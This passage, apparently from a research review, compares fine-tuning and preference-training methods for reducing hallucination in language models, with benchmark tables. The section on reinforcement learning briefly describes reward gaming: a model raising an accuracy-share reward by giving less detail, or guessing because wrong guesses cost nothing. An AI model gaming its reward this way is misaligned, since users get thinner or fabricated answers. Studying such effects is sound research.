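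A more useful experiment would test shares between 50% and 100%, because real data falls in that range. By the same quiz, Qwen knew 79.4% of the quizzed claims in the original human answers. A developer needs to know how much raising the share from 80% to 90%, and from 90% to 100%, would help, which this experiment can't show.

The model trained on no known claims should have scored worst, but it beat ordinary SFT on the unedited human answers, by 79.5 to 74.4 on WildHallucinations and 38.4 to 34.1 on Biography. Ordinary SFT had longer training answers, hardly any refusals to learn from, and about two thirds more demonstrations, which means more updates. One or more of these differences must account for several points. Recall Rewrite also differs from ordinary SFT in some of these ways, so part of its lead probably has nothing to do with which claims the model knows.

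### Narrow tests, an imperfect checker and small models

All 1,000 test prompts are requests for a description of one named person or thing. OASST1 also contains requests to explain a process, compare options or fix a program, but the tests don't show whether answers to those became more accurate.

The checker can give invented answers high scores. When asked about Glaceon, a Pokémon that evolves from Eevee, the ordinary SFT model wrote that it evolves from Wailord and gave it the wrong type. Becker and colleagues describe the answer as largely fabricated, but the checker marked 15 claims as supported, 4 as false and 4 as impossible to verify, for a score of 79%. The Recall Rewrite model gave Glaceon wings and scored 29%. Its answer wasn't much further from the truth, but it happened to include more details that a search could refute. The checker can also mark vague claims as supported, such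 as a singer having "released several albums", when the rest of the biography is about someone who doesn't exist.

This leniency probably makes ordinary SFT look better than it is on obscure subjects and so understates the value of refusing. Separately, GPT-4o mini both selected the claims for Evidence Rewrite's training data and graded the test, so any mistake it makes consistently could raise that method's score.

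The full comparison covers one 4B model and one dataset. Becker and colleagues repeated only ordinary SFT and Recall Rewrite on OLMo 3 7B, where Recall Rewrite again scored higher. A much larger model would already have learned more of the facts in the same human answers, so these methods would have less to remove. The gains could well be smaller, but nobody has run the comparison at that scale.

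Some evidence for UNIT-cut comes from other data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 10% and 100% of the human-written answers in LFRQA, with and without LIMA. On the original LFRQA answers alone, more data made the model less accurate, and its score on WildHallucinations fell from 82.2% to 73.8%. After they removed the unfamiliar claims, more data made it more accurate. The filter apparently improved accuracy in all sixteen comparisons (four amounts of data, two mixtures and two test sets), because the reported p-value of 0.000015 is the smallest their test can produce from sixteen pairs of scores. The filter also made the answers less helpful, according to GPT-4o, with the same p-value.

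## Whether the gain survives preference training

After SFT, developers usually train a model on preferences, which are judgements of which answer in a pair is better. This stage can undo some of the benefit of careful demonstrations. Judges of helpfulness tend to favour long, detailed answers, and a model that has already given all the facts it knows can only add detail by making it up.

A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example has a prompt P, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises

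L(θ) = −log σ(β [log(p_θ(y⁺|P) / p_ref(y⁺|P)) − log(p_θ(y⁻|P) / p_ref(y⁻|P))]),

where p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It treats each answer as a whole, so a false claim in a preferred answer gets the same encouragement as the true claims around it.

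### What happens when only helpfulness counts

Lin and colleagues first ran this stage in the ordinary way on Llama 2 70B. The model they had trained on human answers wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions, then graded them from 1 to 5. The best and worst answers to each instruction formed a pair. The grading prompt awards points for relevance, completeness, clarity and apparent expertise, but none explicitly for truth, and the grader has no evidence to check the answers against.

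After preference training, the model was judged more helpful than its predecessor in 72.9% of Alpaca Eval comparisons, with answers that were 64% longer. On biographies, its FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. Unsupported claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while supported claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6, so only about 30% of the added claims were supported.

Ordinary DPO did less harm on the other two tests. It raised the Alpaca Fact score from 38.6 to 41.6. It lowered the FAVA score by 1.5 points, but the model added 6.9 supported claims per answer and only 1.0 unsupported claim. A model can probably write a longer answer to a typical instruction without going beyond what it knows, but it soon runs out of facts about a little-known person.

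In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) also found a loss of accuracy when they trained Google's small Gemma 2B on general preference data, which compares answers written by several different models. On requests for detailed descriptions of objects, the share of the model's claims supported by evidence fell from 77.4% to 69.9%.

### Ranking a model's own answers by accuracy

DPO can also reward accuracy directly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that later methods build on. The method samples several answers to a prompt, scores each for accuracy, and forms pairs in which the more accurate answer is preferred. The score is either FActScore, which checks the answer against Wikipedia, or a measure of the model's own confidence.

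For the second kind of score, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. This resembles Recall Rewrite's quiz, but the score doesn't depend on whether those answers match the claim. If the model attributed the lyrics from "Dear Prudence" to U2 all 20 times, a claim that they are by the Beatles would still get a perfect score.

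Preference training with FActScore pairs raised the share of correct claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies from 70.1% to 89.5%, and the number of correct claims per biography from 12.2 to 17.1. The model was trained only to write biographies and was tested on 59 well-known people, so the result is weak evidence about obscure subjects or general helpfulness.

In their biography pilot, Lin and colleagues applied the same recipe to people whose fame varied more. They reused the biographies that the pretrained Llama 2 7B had written for SFT, formed every possible pair about the same person, preferred the one with the higher FActScore, and dropped ties. DPO on these pairs gave a FActScore of 41.6, compared with 37.9 after SFT on the model's own biographies.

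### Why better answers can make a worse teacher

The pilot also ran DPO on pairs in which the preferred biography came from the model with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt, and the rejected one came from the same model without them. The starting model, which had been trained on retrieval-assisted biographies, scored 35.7. After DPO, the score fell to 23.5, even though the preferred biographies were much more accurate than the rejected ones.

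| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Then DPO, own biographies ranked by accuracy | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Then DPO, retrieval-assisted preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to unfamiliar facts in the preferred biographies. The structure of the pairs suggests how this might happen. Suppose the preferred, retrieval-assisted biography of the invented chemist Marta Hollenbeck puts her birth in Graz in 1893, while the model's own version puts it in Vienna in 1901. The model can't infer from her name why the Graz version is preferred. But across hundreds of pairs, it can learn other differences between the two kinds of text, such as a denser style or more exact dates and titles. It can then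 write that way about anyone, with invented details.

Two biographies written from the same prompt don't differ in this systematic way. One may be more accurate by luck, but luck should mostly cancel out across biographies of many people. A more consistent difference is that the better biography contains more of the kinds of claim the model tends to get right.

Longer preferred biographies in the training pairs probably don't explain why the trained model wrote 47.6 claims per biography. On the test people, the pretrained model wrote 34.5 claims with retrieved passages and 36.4 without, so the preferred biographies were probably no longer than the rejected ones.

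Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MASK-DPO*, found the same failure in Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of factual questions, 49.2% of the untuned chat model's sentences were free of errors. Training the model to prefer answers written with a reference document over answers written without one lowered this share to 39.4% and more than doubled the number of sentences it wrote. The researchers suggest that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the failure.

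The paper's other comparison supports that reading. When InternLM2 7B wrote both answers in each pair, Llama's score rose to 59.4%. Some of the preferred answers must have contained facts that Llama didn't know, but both answers came from the same model and the same kind of prompt, so style didn't indicate which was better. Using Llama's own answers raised the score further, to 77.5%. This suggests that unfamiliar facts make preference data less useful, but that the data becomes harmful when preferred and rejected answers differ systematically.

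### FLAME's second stage

FLAME's preference stage therefore uses only the model's own answers. It keeps the ordinary helpfulness pairs for all instructions and adds accuracy pairs for the fact-seeking ones:

1. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each instruction.
2. The same model grades each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5.
3. For fact-seeking instructions, a separate checker splits each answer into claims, compares them with ten retrieved passages, and computes the share that are correct.
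4. The answers with the highest and lowest shares form a pair, and the more accurate one is preferred.
5. If the helpfulness grades of the two answers differ by more than 0.5, the developer discards the pair.

The last step keeps accuracy from conflicting too directly with helpfulness. It probably also keeps FLAME from training the model to refuse. If one of four answers were "I don't know anything about Hollenbeck," it would presumably get a low helpfulness grade, and this step would discard any pair that matched it with a full biography.

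The accuracy checker is weak. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found, the correlation with human rankings was 0.34 (Kendall's tau). If there are no ties, it orders about two pairs in three the way people do. The best and worst of four answers should be easier to tell apart than two random ones, but many of the preferences are still likely to be wrong.

The next table separates the contributions of the two stages. "SFT change" means the model started from FLAME's mixture of human and self-written answers, and "DPO change" means the second stage included accuracy pairs. Win rates are against the model with neither change. Each accuracy cell gives the FActScore, then the numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer.

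| Llama 2 70B after DPO | Neither change | SFT change only | DPO change only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Biography | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 46.3 (24.0 / 28.7) | 44.9 (23.7 / 30.3) | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) |
| Alpaca Fact | 41.6 (22.9 / 34.6) | 43.9 (21.6 / 28.8) | 45.0 (23.1 / 28.7) | 48.7 (24.1 / 25.5) |
| FAVA | 52.9 (28.1 / 26.8) | 55.0 (25.4 / 22.0) | 56.4 (27.1 / 23.3) | 58.9 (29.0 / 22.2) |

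The full method scores 5.6 points higher than ordinary training on biographies and 6.0 to 7.1 points higher on the other two tests, with no sign of reduced helpfulness. The SFT change contributes more than the DPO change on biographies but less on the other two tests.

To see whether the benefit of better demonstrations survives, one can compare the lead that the SFT change gives at each point:

| Lead from the SFT change | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After DPO with accuracy pairs |
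|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Alpaca Fact | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| FAVA | −0.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Most of the lead on biographies survives DPO, and a new lead appears on FAVA. Differences of about a point are probably noise on tests this small, but all six differences after DPO are positive. Part of each lead may come from differences in the preference data, because each starting model wrote and graded the answers it then trained on.

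The absolute accuracy of FLAME's fine-tuned model on biographies fell from 49.5 to 47.9 during preference training, even with the accuracy pairs. Its biographies gained an average of 6.0 supported claims and 9.0 unsupported ones. The finished model makes 28.5 unsupported claims per biography, more than the model fine-tuned on human answers made before its preference training.

Training on accuracy pairs alone avoids much of this growth but makes the model less helpful. When it started from human answers, this training gave a biography score of 47.1 with 23.9 unsupported claims, but a win rate of only 40.8. Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect of the combination with biographies of two actors. For the little-known Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME's model wrote a shorter one. For the much better-known Ji Sung, both models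 wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies.

### Scoring sentences instead of whole answers

An answer preferred for its accuracy usually still contains errors, and DPO makes those errors more likely too. Gu and colleagues use a checker to label each sentence, then compute the loss from only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. This is the same idea as deleting single claims from a demonstration, except that the text stays intact and the sentences are dropped only from the loss.

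On the factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% with ordinary DPO on the same kind of data and 77.5% with the masks. But the checker that produced these scores had also labelled the training data. Measured by FActScore on the same questions, the gain from the masks was only 2.1 points. On biographies, which the model hadn't trained on, the full method raised FActScore from 30.3 to 39.4. Unsupported claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and supported ones fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

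Huang and Chen also label sentences, but they train with KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each text rather than pairs of texts. A sentence counts as good only if evidence supports every claim in it. A whole answer counts as good if it scores well on a combined measure of accuracy and number of claims (up to a target of 100), so the training rewards detail as well as accuracy.

It mainly added detail. Gemma 2B's answers grew from 66.8 claims to 135.1, while the supported share rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Each answer therefore had roughly 56 more supported claims and 12 more unsupported ones. This is a large improvement for a user who wants a thorough overview, but it isn't a reduction in hallucination.

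### Reinforcement learning

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training and a reward function scores them, which gives the model more chances to exploit a badly designed reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that if the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a model can raise it just by giving less detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two alternatives. One reward combines accuracy with detail and relevance. The other is a yes-or-no reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency with retrieved evidence.

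Rewards also affect whether a model keeps the refusals it learned in SFT. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess is never worse than a refusal. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes TruthRL, which gives different rewards to correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. If these rewards are 1, −1 and 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is better than expressing uncertainty only when p is above one half.

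Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and training often rewards only the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied how this affects false claims in the reasoning. They trained six open models on factual questions, collected false claims from reasoning that had led to a correct answer, and turned each claim into a multiple-choice question. Later versions of the models chose the false claim more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false claims from questions outside the training set.

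Models learned claims they had retracted in their own reasoning almost as well as claims they hadn't. They also became less likely to abstain on the false claims that training had rewarded. Multiple-choice tests don't show how often such claims would appear in a long answer, but the result extends the objection to FLAME's unchecked demonstrations. A model's own text can still teach it falsehoods, and rewarding correct final answers doesn't filter them out.

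### Recall Rewrite against a full training pipeline

OLMo 3 7B allows a comparison with complete post-training, because its developers released the model after each stage: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Becker and colleagues tested all three versions. They also fine-tuned the same pretrained model on OASST1, once with the original human answers and once with answers from Recall Rewrite. They used the same tests as in their Qwen comparison and again counted refusals as fully supported.

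| WildHallucinations | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 7 | 6,939 | 77.9% | 75.6 |
| Official DPO | 25 | 7,566 | 76.6% | 76.5 |
| Official reinforcement learning | 29 | 7,235 | 78.5% | 78.4 |
| SFT on OASST1 | 6 | 7,830 | 77.9% | 75.8 |
| Recall Rewrite on OASST1 | 40 | 6,730 | 82.7% | 82.5 |

| Biography | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
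|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 34.7 |
| Official DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 66.3 |
| Official reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4 |
| SFT on OASST1 | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 35.2 |
| Recall Rewrite on OASST1 | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 56.6 |

Recall Rewrite scores higher than the final official model on WildHallucinations (82.5 to 78.4) but lower on Biography (56.6 to 72.4). Refusals explain little of the WildHallucinations gap, since the averages without them are 81.0 and 77.1. They explain much more of the Biography gap, where the averages without them are 42.9 for Recall Rewrite and 49.1 for the official model. Even that smaller gap is hard to interpret, because the official model refused nearly twice as many prompts and so probably avoided more of the people who are hardest to write about.

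Converting the percentages into counts makes the official model's advantage on Biography clearer. It made about 1,130 more supported claims than Recall Rewrite and only about 370 more unsupported ones. On WildHallucinations, Recall Rewrite made about 500 fewer supported claims than the official model and about 570 fewer unsupported ones, which most people would probably consider a modest improvement. Recall Rewrite used fewer than 3,500 demonstrations and no later training stage.

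The official models also show that preference training doesn't have to increase errors. OLMo's DPO version made about 6,200 unsupported claims on Biography, down from 10,500 for the SFT version, while supported claims rose by nearly 600. In FLAME's baseline, ordinary DPO increased both kinds of claim. Much of the difference must come from refusals, which rose from 9 to 200 in OLMo.

Becker and colleagues didn't test Recall Rewrite together with DPO or reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether the gains add together. FLAME's results are encouraging, but its SFT stage doesn't deliberately teach refusals, whereas Recall Rewrite's high scores on Biography depend heavily on them. If a helpfulness judge scores a confident biography of Hollenbeck above an admission of ignorance, preference training could quickly remove those refusals. OLMo's own preference stage appears to teach refusals,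 so running it on the Recall Rewrite model might only produce the refusals that OLMo's stage already teaches. A fair test would put both OASST1 models through the same later stages and compare their answers about people neither model refuses to describe.
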